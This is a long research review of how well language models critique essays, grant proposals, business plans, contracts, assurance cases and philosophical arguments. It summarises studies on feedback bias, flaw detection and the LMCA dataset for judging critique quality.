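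A model that often praises student essays may be sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear, or the essays may deserve the praise. To measure sycophancy in feedback, researchers would need to keep the essay the same and change only what the model is told about the writer or the writer's feelings.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) addresses a closely related question by studying how feedback varies with a description of the student. Tan's own summary, *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (2026), reports that four popular models changed their feedback when they had information about a student's identity, learning needs or motivation. When the description marked students by race, language or disability, the models often overused praise, assumed limited ability and gave less substantive critique, which leaves those students with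 less help on their arguments.

The models softened their criticism, possibly because of stereotypes about what a student can manage rather than a tendency to flatter. The result therefore doesn't show how much a model softens its criticism when users say that an essay is their own or that they are proud of it. But information about the writer can change the criticism, which is a reason to leave it out of the prompt when it is irrelevant to the argument.

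### Liking the feedback and writing a better essay

Students often like feedback from models. Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, gave physics students GPT-4o's comments on short written arguments explaining how they had solved a problem. Most rated the comments mostly useful and mostly accurate. Students who had got the problem wrong rated them about as highly as those who had got it right. The feedback may have suited both groups, but students who misunderstood the physics were also poorly placed to judge its accuracy. Students did not revise their arguments in this study, so their ratings are its only evidence about the quality of the feedback.

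A randomised trial by Meyer and colleagues (2024), which Chen and colleagues describe, measured both liking and revision. It compared GPT-3.5's feedback with a general instruction to revise, using 459 secondary students who wrote argumentative essays in English as a foreign language. Meyer and colleagues reported the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

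| Outcome | Advantage for students with GPT-3.5's feedback (*d*) |
| --- | --- |
| Rated usefulness | 1.19 |
| Motivation for future writing | 0.36 |
| Positive emotions | 0.34 |
| Quality of the revised essay | 0.19 |
| Quality of a new essay on another topic | 0.13 (not significant) |

The effect on rated usefulness was about six times the effect on the revised essays. Comparing the feedback with an instruction to revise somewhat exaggerates the effect on usefulness, since almost any specific comment will seem more useful than that instruction. An automated system scored each essay as a whole, so even the small improvement in the essays could have come from better sentences instead of better support for the claims.

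Chen and colleagues also describe a trial by Kinder and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to testing reasoning. The 269 trainee teachers in the trial read a case, decided whether a fictitious teacher had diagnosed a student's problem correctly, and justified the decision in writing. Some then received GPT-4's feedback on their own answer, and the others received a standard expert explanation. Everyone then wrote about a new case. Those who had received GPT-4's feedback justified their decisions slightly better, according to raters who didn't know which group they were in, but the feedback had a far larger effect on length, with trainees who received it writing more. They were no more likely to make the right decision.

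*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) tested whether better feedback leads to better essay revisions, using small language models in place of students. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments on each aspect of an essay, and trained judge models picked the best and the worst. The small models revised more effectively with the best comments. Models don't get tired or discouraged, so this tests whether the comments contain usable instructions and is only weak evidence of what a teenager would do with them.

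The larger gains come from systems in which a teacher checks the model's comments. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) covers 28,977 cases in which school students revised their writing after such feedback. The average grade teachers gave rose from 75.2 for the first version to 80.3 for the second. Students usually improve an essay somewhat by revising it, so the rise can't all be credited to the feedback.

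*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised trial with 354 undergraduates. Some students received feedback from teaching assistants alone. For the others, the assistants could adopt, edit or reject a model's suggestions before students saw them. Students in the second group produced better revisions, with a *d* of 0.50, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. The trial is good evidence for giving a model's suggestions to a competent marker, who can remove false alarms and choose what matters. It doesn't show that students would do as well with unfiltered suggestions.

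## Critiques of business strategies, grant proposals and other plans

There is no agreed standard for checking a model's criticisms of a business strategy, comparable to teachers' marking rubrics or conferences' review forms. There is also very little direct evidence on whether experts would accept a model's individual criticisms of a strategy document. The closest studies cover criticism of grant proposals and contracts, scores for business plans, and advice to people who run or plan a business.

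*Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulates firms in which a model plays the "red team" and attacks proposals in strategy memos before the board decides. The project can't show whether these criticisms were sound, because models also did the judging, and in one run the judge wasn't independent of the decision-maker.

### Why plans are harder to check than papers

A research paper is supposed to contain its own evidence, so a careful reader can often tell from the text when the conclusion goes further than the results.

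Much of the evidence for a plan is outside the document that proposes it. Suppose the councillor who wants Sunday opening adds that existing staff will cover the extra shifts. Their contracts may rule out Sunday work, or most of them may have already refused, without the proposal mentioning it. A critic who has only the proposal can fairly say that the claim is unsupported, but can't say whether it is false. The critic also can't tell whether the councillor has no evidence or has put it in a staffing report that the committee read last week.

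Researchers also can't just wait to see whether a plan succeeds, because that takes a long time and doesn't settle which criticisms were right. Lending might rise because a local bookshop closed, even though the councillor's reasoning was poor, and a well-argued plan can fail because of a flood.

### Flaws planted in grant proposals

Planting flaws avoids the wait. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, used six real applications by computer scientists to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. They designed 42 alterations, each meant to make a proposal worse in one of six areas:

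- Funding: they cut a staff member's time to 1 per cent, inflated budgets or removed the reasons for costs.
- Timeline: they squeezed the work into an unrealistic period or ran it past the funder's limit.
- Competency: they removed key people or the evidence of their skills.
- Alignment: they changed the funder's call for proposals, so that the project no longer fitted it.
- Clarity: they deleted explanations of acronyms, figures, details of the method or statements of what was new.
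- Impact: they replaced the people who would benefit with irrelevant ones, or removed the long-term outcomes.

The reviewer was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Because the proposals were confidential, Thorne and colleagues ran it on isolated machines, each with a single graphics processor. They tried three set-ups. In the simplest, the model reviewed the whole proposal from a single prompt. In the second, it reviewed four groups of sections separately. In the third, a "council", it played five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. Each character wrote a review and ranked the others' reviews, and a chair merged the results.

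Three judge models then voted on whether each review had criticised the inserted flaw or an obvious consequence of it. The table gives the share of reviews that fully identified the flaw, calculated from the published counts.

| Area of the flaw | Single prompt | Section by section | Council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
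| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Competency | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The alignment flaws were the easiest to find. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many funding calls in training and noticed when one looked odd. A simpler explanation is that the model had both the funder's requirements and the proposal in front of it, so it could compare them. When a key person is missing from the team, there is no such comparison to make, and a reviewer has to work out which skills the project needs and then notice that nobody has them. The systems in Litvak's test had similar trouble with some deleted passages in psychology papers.

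Some of the clarity flaws were only surface problems, such as missing connecting phrases and changes to acronyms. No set-up flagged these, but that would matter little to an applicant. Other clarity flaws, such as vaguer methods and missing claims of novelty, do affect the case for funding.

Working section by section nearly doubled the detection rate, in line with the gain the AAAI-26 organisers got from asking about each aspect of a paper separately. Part of the gain may come from the model making more complaints, and the test didn't count false ones. The section-by-section set-up gave scores about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale and generated several times as much text as the single prompt, counting the model's reasoning.

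The council used roughly seven times as much input text as the single prompt and did no better. All five characters were the same model, so they probably missed much the same flaws. Litvak and Nguyen and colleagues had more success combining different models.

Scores from the single prompt and the council were also close to random. Thorne and colleagues generated each review five times and calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals. The share was 14 per cent for the single prompt, 11 per cent for the council and 50 per cent for the section-by-section reviews. A proposal that got a 4 from the single prompt could easily have got a 3 or a 5 if the prompt had been run again.

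A leading model would probably find more of these flaws, because GPT-OSS-20B is far weaker than GPT-5.5, which found most of the errors planted in papers. But a company that won't send its strategy to an outside service may have to use a model about the size of GPT-OSS-20B.

### What experienced reviewers thought of the extra points

Two of the six proposals had four expert reviews each, so Thorne and colleagues could look for points that only the models had raised. They split the reviews into individual claims and asked experienced EPSRC reviewers to rate 500 of them, 302 from people and 198 from models. For each claim, the raters said whether it was valid, how much they agreed with it, and how much it would change the score if correct.

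Thorne and colleagues conclude that the models' feedback was largely valid. The 89.5 per cent they report alongside this conclusion is how often raters gave a claim the same label, not the share of claims the raters accepted.

Praise made up between 38 and 52 per cent of each set-up's claims. Raters tended to agree more with positive claims than with negative ones, and this tendency was much stronger for claims made by the models. The correlation between how positive a claim was and how far raters agreed with it was 0.26 for human reviewers, 0.43 for the single prompt, 0.61 for the section-by-section reviews and 0.73 for the council. This limits the models' usefulness to someone who wants to know what is wrong with a plan.

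Raters tended to place the section-by-section and council claims towards the serious end of the significance scale, and the single prompt's claims around the middle. Human reviewers made more minor remarks, many of them simple approval. But raters had to assume that each claim was correct when they judged its significance, so even the mistaken summer objection to the library figures would get a high mark.

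The models' extra points were often about compliance. Under ethics, for example, their critiques covered data protection law, data governance and environmental sustainability, where the human reviewers mostly said the arrangements were adequate. Thorne and colleagues think experienced reviewers consider such points too small to put before a funding panel. An applicant might still want to address them, but doing so wouldn't show that the project was worth the money.

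The raters worked at the same university as the applicants, and for confidentiality they saw only one section of a proposal at a time. So they couldn't judge whether a model's critique had identified that the budget in one section didn't cover the work described in another.

### Predicting success and criticising reasoning

A model could be good at predicting which plans will succeed without finding a flaw in any of them. For example, it might learn that experienced founders tend to do well and score plans by the founders' records. A critic can also correctly identify a flawed step in a plan that goes on to succeed.

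Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, had a language model score 138 business plans from a start-up competition on the same ten criteria that investors had used. Three to five investors had scored each plan. The model's average scores correlated with the investors' at 0.52, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. The model and the investors agreed most about finances and least about how innovative the idea was.

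The investors' scores were themselves guesses about the future, and the study didn't track how the businesses performed, so it compared one forecast with another. The model also commented on each plan's strengths and weaknesses. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that such feedback could ease the shortage of good advice for entrepreneurs, but they compared only the scores, and nobody rated the comments.

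In an early example of real criticism from the same paper, Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a paragraph about a business school that had received a billion dollars and planned to specialise in technology and entrepreneurship. They asked the model to play devil's advocate, and it produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built around current technology could quickly go out of date and that a disruptive school might struggle to get accreditation. Csaszar and colleagues called all 15 reasonable, but nobody else assessed them. Most of the objections the paper describes would apply to nearly any school with that strategy. They may be worth raising, but they don't identify an unsupported claim in this particular plan. The model had little chance to do better because it had only a paragraph to work from.

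*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that leading models in recent tests could write coherent business strategies but had difficulty adapting them and dealing with competitors' responses. Writing a strategy is a different task from critiquing one, but a critic with the same weakness might accept a plan to cut prices without considering how rivals would respond.

### Help for people revising a strategy

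Another approach is to test whether plans improve when people revise them with a model's help. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, did this in December 2024 with 976 managers recruited online. Each manager wrote at least 250 words on how a new technology company could halve restaurant food waste within five years and make a profit, then revised the text.

Camuffo and colleagues randomly assigned the managers to revise on their own, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with a system of three GPT-4o assistants. In that system, one assistant directed each request, a second proposed theories of how the business would create value, and a third coached the manager in refining them. Two experts rated every text before and after revision without knowing the writer's group.

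| Change compared with revising alone | GPT-4o chat | Three assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, rated by experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Chance of success, estimated by experts | +6.2 points | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| Chance of success, estimated by the writer | +1.7 points (borderline) | +3.3 points |
| Writer's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |

The ordinary chat improved the strategies a little. The three assistants did not improve them on average but made people more optimistic, so a manager's confidence after such a session is weak evidence that the plan has improved. Even people who revised alone raised their estimate of success by about five percentage points.

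The results differed for the 184 people with at least ten years of management experience, whose strategies improved by 0.42 points with the three assistants. The paper's table shows that their confidence also rose by 0.39 points, more than in the sample as a whole, although the paper describes the result as better quality without inflated confidence. Among the 113 people with doctorates, the three assistants raised their estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points with no significant gain in quality. These groups are small, so the differences between them need to be replicated.

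The managers often asked for something other than criticism. In their first message, 32 per cent tried to hand over the whole task, while 27 per cent asked for an evaluation or for help refining their own text. The experts rated the strategies, not the assistants' comments, on novelty, feasibility, environmental and financial impact, and overall quality. A strategy could therefore improve because GPT-4o supplied a better idea, even if the original flaw in the reasoning remained or disappeared only because the old text was replaced.

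### Advice in real businesses

A field experiment in Kenya measured sales and profits. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, it ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses such as car washes and food stalls. Half could ask a GPT-4-based business adviser on WhatsApp anything they liked, and the other half got an online training guide.

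*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the AI adviser had no detectable effect on average. When the researchers divided the businesses by their performance before the experiment, they found that the adviser had lowered the weaker group's performance by nearly 10 per cent and may have raised the stronger group's by over 15 per cent.

Stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The adviser gave everyone some generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, and some suited to their particular business. Weaker performers more often followed the generic suggestions, which cut their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger performers chose ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting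 out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

Nobody randomised which suggestions the owners followed, so this explanation is less certain than the gap between the groups. For example, weaker businesses might have had less money to try anything except a price cut. The experiment also tested a 2023 model's advice rather than its criticism of a written plan.

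Still, the Kenya study shows a risk that hardly arises with papers. A business owner who acts on a generic suggestion such as "Consider lowering your prices" can lose money, while a generic comment on a paper mostly wastes the author's time. The weaker businesses in Kenya seem to have been worse than the STOC authors at discarding bad suggestions.

### A leaning towards fashionable strategies

Generic advice may also lean in a particular direction. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, gave seven models seven choices between opposing business strategies, presenting each choice 50 times. The choices included whether to compete by offering something distinctive or by selling a standard product cheaply, and whether to use technology to replace workers or to support them.

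Most models usually chose the same side. They favoured distinctive products over low costs, supporting workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", because the models preferred whatever is fashionable in management writing. The models were divided only on whether to explore new markets or improve the existing business.

The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with GPT-5 in ChatGPT to see whether better prompts would help. For the choices about distinctive products and about workers, every change of prompt moved the share of fashionable answers by less than 2 per cent. Answers to the other five choices varied more, mostly because of the order of the options in the prompt. In another 15,000 or so trials, the researchers described the company, which ranged from a technology start-up to a traditional construction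 firm. This changed the share of fashionable answers by 11 per cent on average, and sometimes raised it. When ChatGPT didn't have to choose between two strategies, it often recommended both, even where they need conflicting skills.

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, in which articles praising innovation far outnumber those about efficient supply chains. McBride (2026) similarly argues that language models are "mean articulation machines" that are sensitive to how often things occur in their training data.

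Romasanta and colleagues don't report a correct answer for each company, so their results can't show how often the models' steady preference for the fashionable choice was a mistake. Context also sometimes affects models' answers more than it did in that study. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that describing a company's culture substantially changed how models answered questions about sustainability.

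The experiment tested choices rather than critiques, but the same leaning could distort a critique. Suppose a discount grocer plans to halve its range of products, order more of each and pass the savings on to customers. The plan assumes that suppliers will give a discount on larger orders but includes no price quotes from them. A model that prefers distinctive products might object that the plan doesn't set the shop apart, which criticizes the kind of strategy but misses the unsupported claim about suppliers. The same model might approve of a plan for a premium food hall without checking whether anyone nearby would pay the prices.

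Researchers could test whether a model criticizes unfashionable strategies more harshly by giving it pairs of plans that recommend opposite strategies on equally weak evidence. Until someone does, readers can follow a suggestion from Romasanta and colleagues and ask the model for the strongest case for the option it seems biased against.

### Details that belong in another document

Criticisms of missing detail are especially hard to judge when a document is one of several. *LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples from law. Law students drafted operating agreements, the contracts that set out how the owners of a small company will run it. A language model reviewed the drafts, and a law professor and the student who wrote the agreement responded.

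One of the model's criticisms was that an operating agreement left out details of the company's operations. The details were missing, but both the professor and the student rejected the criticism. The student wrote that "no business consists of one document" and explained that leases and other agreements would cover such matters. Putting them in the operating agreement would make it less flexible and give the owners more to argue about.

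The model also complained that the agreement required unanimous decisions, which could lead to deadlock. The professor thought this was much less of a problem in a company with two members, and the student had chosen the rule to make the owners talk and compromise. The model wrongly said that the agreement didn't define "capital contribution".

But the model also found a real flaw. The agreement gave members the first right to buy a departing member's share but included no method for valuing it. The professor called this criticism "absolutely accurate, a real problem with the agreement". This detail was also missing, and its absence mattered because the members could end up in a dispute with no agreed way to set a price. So not every complaint about missing detail is a surface critique. It depends on whether leaving the detail out would cause a problem, and judging that takes some knowledge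 of how people use the document.

These few worked examples can't show how often a model makes either kind of comment. The professor also had limited experience of legal practice.

Assurance cases, which safety engineers write, look more promising for a language model to review because their arguments are explicit. An assurance case argues that a system such as a medical device or a car is safe, secure or reliable enough to use. It breaks this main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence such as test results, much as Toulmin's model of argument would.

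Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules and used them to write prompts. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on cases from healthcare, computing and the car industry, and rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could detect and describe some real problems, but they sometimes made things up or wrote comments too generic to help the developers. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews. Generic comments also turn up in reviews of papers and essays, and they appeared here even though an assurance case sets out every claim and its evidence.

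People reviewing assurance cases have a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers who had to find the argument in a huge document commented on the document's presentation instead. The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A model that reads only the main document can check whether each claim cites some evidence, but not whether a cited test report shows what the engineers say it does.

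## Judging critiques of arguments that have no agreed answer

Many questions in ethics, politics and long-range planning have no known answer to check a view against and no agreed method for finding one. A reviewer who doubts a claim in a safety case can ask to see the test report, but there is no equivalent check for utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall.

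People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a particular objection to it is good or bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this to test language models in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected position texts on philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects, gathered critiques of each text, and rated the critiques themselves. They then asked models to rate the same critiques and measured how far the two sets of ratings differed. The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), tests models as judges of critiques without requiring them to write any.

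### Rating the objection instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary exchange in which Alice argues for utilitarianism and Bob has two possible replies. He could say that consequences aren't all that matters, citing the trolley problem, in which most people's judgement depends on how the deaths come about as well as how many people die. Or he could say that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of good at stake are infinite.

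Both replies are sensible if Alice hasn't already dealt with them. The reply about consequences is more central to her view, but it relies on intuitions she may not share. The reply about infinity is easier to make rigorous, but it hardly matters if Alice said she was only talking about finite cases. A reader can accept these judgments without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

Cooper and colleagues can't prove that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions, but they point out that philosophers have settled very few of their large debates, even though both sides often recognise the same arguments as important and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. The example also shows why a rater needs the position text, since the same objection can be strong against one version of a view and irrelevant to another.

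The September 2025 version of the dataset has 442 position texts and 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by language models. Books were the largest source of positions, followed by magazines, blogs and online forums. Rating one critique of a short text took about 5 to 15 minutes.

### What the raters scored

Raters gave each critique several scores between 0 and 1:

- Centrality is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
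- Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, including any parts that don't matter to its main point.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the proportion of the critique that neither argues against the position nor helps the reader understand the argument.
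- The overall score is how good the critique is, all things considered.

A further score records whether the critique sticks to a single issue.

Raters start the overall score by multiplying centrality by strength, which estimates how much of the position's support the critique removes. Suppose the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, that either would be enough for Z, and that Z is therefore 75 per cent likely. If X is false, Z is only 50 per cent likely, a third less than before, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that makes X half as likely as it seemed has a strength of 0.5. The product is 1/6, which matches the proportional fall in Z's probability from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

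Raters then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation buried in confused and mistaken text might get only 0.5.

In the library example, the mistaken objection about summer would score high on centrality, because the councillor's case depends on the 20 per cent rise, but 0 on strength. The objection about the new building would score high on both.

Under the rubric, a critic who says only that a position doesn't justify its claims should get a strength score of 0. Complaints about tone usually add nothing. Raters also give no credit for a point that anyone holding the position would already accept, such as that a policy might have some downsides. Even a critic who names a particular unsupported claim should get a low strength score unless the claim is obviously suspect or the critic gives a reason to doubt it. For example, "You give no evidence that the other eleven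 branches would respond as Northside did" might score rather low unless the critic added that most of them are in office districts that empty at weekends.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. One position text in LMCA says that this is easy, and uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels to show it. In paraphrase:

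1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the position text, both premises are descriptive, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether those beliefs are true. The conclusion, however, is a moral obligation.

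One critique accepts the logic but objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This objection is mistaken, though it sounds right because the word is there. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone who believed that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it without contradiction.

Another critique locates the hidden "ought" in premise 2. The argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. We could check premise 1 by asking Aunt Dahlia, but to check premise 2 we would have to know, among other things, whether Bertie really ought to marry Madeline.

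Three of the researchers rated both critiques. Cooper and colleagues also published the rating that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, gave the first.

| Score | "Ought" is in premise 1: experts | "Ought" is in premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | "Ought" is in premise 2: experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
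| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The experts gave both critiques full marks for centrality and nearly full marks for clarity, so the difference in their overall scores comes from whether the objection works.

Before giving its scores, Opus 4 wrote that premise 1 "describes what someone believes", which is why the critique fails. But it then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and it called the critique devastating. Someone who asked Opus 4 whether this objection was any good would have come away wrongly confident in it.

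This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes in the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues call it a fairly typical kind of failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Prompts with worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

### Scoring the order of the critiques

The main measure in the 2025 paper ignores how high a model's scores are and looks only at how it orders critiques of the same position. Take two critiques, and let *H*₁ be the expert's overall score for the better one and *H*₂ the score for the worse one. The model's error on this pair is

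- 0 if the model also scores the better critique higher
- (*H*₁ − *H*₂) / 2 if the model gives them equal scores
- *H*₁ − *H*₂ if the model scores the worse critique higher.

For each position,

ranking error = sum of the errors on all pairs ÷ number of pairs

and the final figure is the average over all positions. Lower is better. If the expert scores are 0.45 and 0.43, getting the order wrong costs only 0.02, which is sensible because a difference that small may be noise.

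With Aunt Dahlia, getting the order wrong carries the largest possible penalty, because Cooper scored the two critiques 0 and 1. Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9, but the paper doesn't report its score for the good one. If that score was 0.95, the order is right and the error is 0, even though the model overrated a worthless critique by 0.9. If it was 0.85, the error is 1.

A model with a low ranking error can therefore help someone choose among several objections, but the low error is little evidence of whether its verdict on a single objection can be trusted.

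Cooper and colleagues had reason to set the absolute scores aside, because these depend heavily on how generous a model is in general, which has little to do with understanding arguments. Measured by mean squared error, only a few of the leading models came closer to the experts' scores than a rater who gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3, even though such a rater could not pick out the good objections.

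A second measure in the paper does use absolute scores. Half of it is the difference between the model's overall score and the expert's. The other half is a weighted mix of the differences on the remaining scores, with centrality and strength multiplied together. For Opus 4's rating of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, compared with Cooper's, this gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73

where the three terms are for the overall score, the product of centrality and strength, and correctness. Opus 4's average over the whole dataset was 0.242.

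### How the 2025 models did

GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, 0.080. A judge that rated critiques at random had an error of 0.173.

| Judge | Ranking error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

These figures come from 856 pairs of critiques, and most have a margin of error of about 0.02 either way, so the order of the top few could easily be luck.

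The random judge gets half the pairs wrong, so its error should be about half the average gap between the experts' scores, which puts that gap at roughly 0.35. A judge that got every pair wrong would have an error equal to the gap. GPT-5's error is about 23 per cent of that maximum, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5 is therefore much better than chance but still far from reliable. GPT-4.1 nano, at the bottom of the table, did no better than guessing.

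Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. Cooper and colleagues hadn't assumed they would, because companies also train models to please users, which could have made the stronger models worse judges.

Having models work through a problem at length before answering, known as "thinking", made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs, each made up of the same model with thinking on and off or two closely related models. The thinking version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error. Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. They suspect that companies train thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the ability doesn't carry over to arguments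 like these.

The prompt is another possible reason. It told every model to think step by step before giving a rating, so the versions without "thinking" were reasoning too, just more briefly.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later tested models with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it had to give a rating immediately and 0.050 when it could reason first. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model, the errors were 0.108 and 0.100. The test was small, but it suggests that some reasoning helps, at least with a strong model. It used a different set of critiques from the 2025 table, so Opus 4.8's 0.050 can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 0.080.

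### Bad critiques that models like

The Qwen model in that experiment made the Aunt Dahlia mistake often. Among critiques that the experts had scored at 0.1 or below, it gave at least 0.9 to 29 per cent of the 58 written by models and to 10 per cent of the 42 written by people. Its average score for the model-written ones was 0.72. (This was before the researchers trained it on the expert ratings.)

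One possible explanation is that the model gave high scores to fluent, confident prose even when the argument was weak. Its scores hardly changed when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it wasn't reacting to particular phrases, but the reworded critiques could still have sounded confident.

A second possible explanation is the way Cooper and colleagues chose the critiques. They had language models write many critiques and their best judge models rate them all. They kept some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, whether or not the rating was deserved, then made the final selection by hand. As a result, a judge model had already overrated many of the bad critiques in the final set. The 29 per cent was therefore measured on unusually deceptive critiques, much as GPT-5's detection rate in *FLAWS* was measured on unusually well-hidden errors.

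For the same reason, LMCA is unsuitable for estimating how often models write bad critiques. Its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, but they aren't a fair sample of what models produce.

The dataset may also be too easy, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. A model could raise its score by recognising the style without following the argument. The raters couldn't see who had written each critique, but they could often tell when it was a language model.

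### One main rater

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the ranking errors in the 2025 table measure agreement with Cooper alone. That would be a serious problem if other experts judged the critiques very differently. Three of Cooper's colleagues each rated more than a hundred of them, so their ratings can be compared with Cooper's first ratings on the second measure, where a lower score means closer agreement.

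| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts were closer to one another than GPT-5 was to Cooper, although not by a huge margin.

Raters also disagreed less about how much damage a critique did overall than about its centrality or strength. One position text praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, for letting them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique replies that a voter who likes A and B and hates C still has to think strategically, because if C has no chance, voting for B as well as A might only help B to beat A. Four raters rated the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores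 all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. Some seem to have seen a strong attack on a minor claim, and others a weaker attack on a more important one. Cooper and colleagues therefore never score a model on centrality or strength separately, only on their product.

In a further check, at least four people rated each of 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. They were told not to give in just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. On one critique, the raters agreed closely about its strength despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, which is good evidence for the idea behind the dataset.

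One disagreement that remained was over a critique of a position text about freedom. According to the text, a lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and says it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. A model that gave it 0.75 would have agreed with three of the four experts but been 0.40 away from Cooper's score.

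All of these raters were collaborators or acquaintances who discussed the arguments together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have agreed less.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the same team published a larger version of LMCA as part of a wider set of tests, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They also changed how they report results, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

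| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Rated critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques rated by Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |
| Main score | Ranking error (lower is better) | Correlation × 100 (higher is better) |

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the correlation is between a model's overall scores and the average of the experts' overall scores. Adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change the correlation, but adding 0.8 only to the scores of bad critiques, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia, lowers it a lot. The new score therefore exposes that kind of mistake better than the ranking error does. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would get only about 85.

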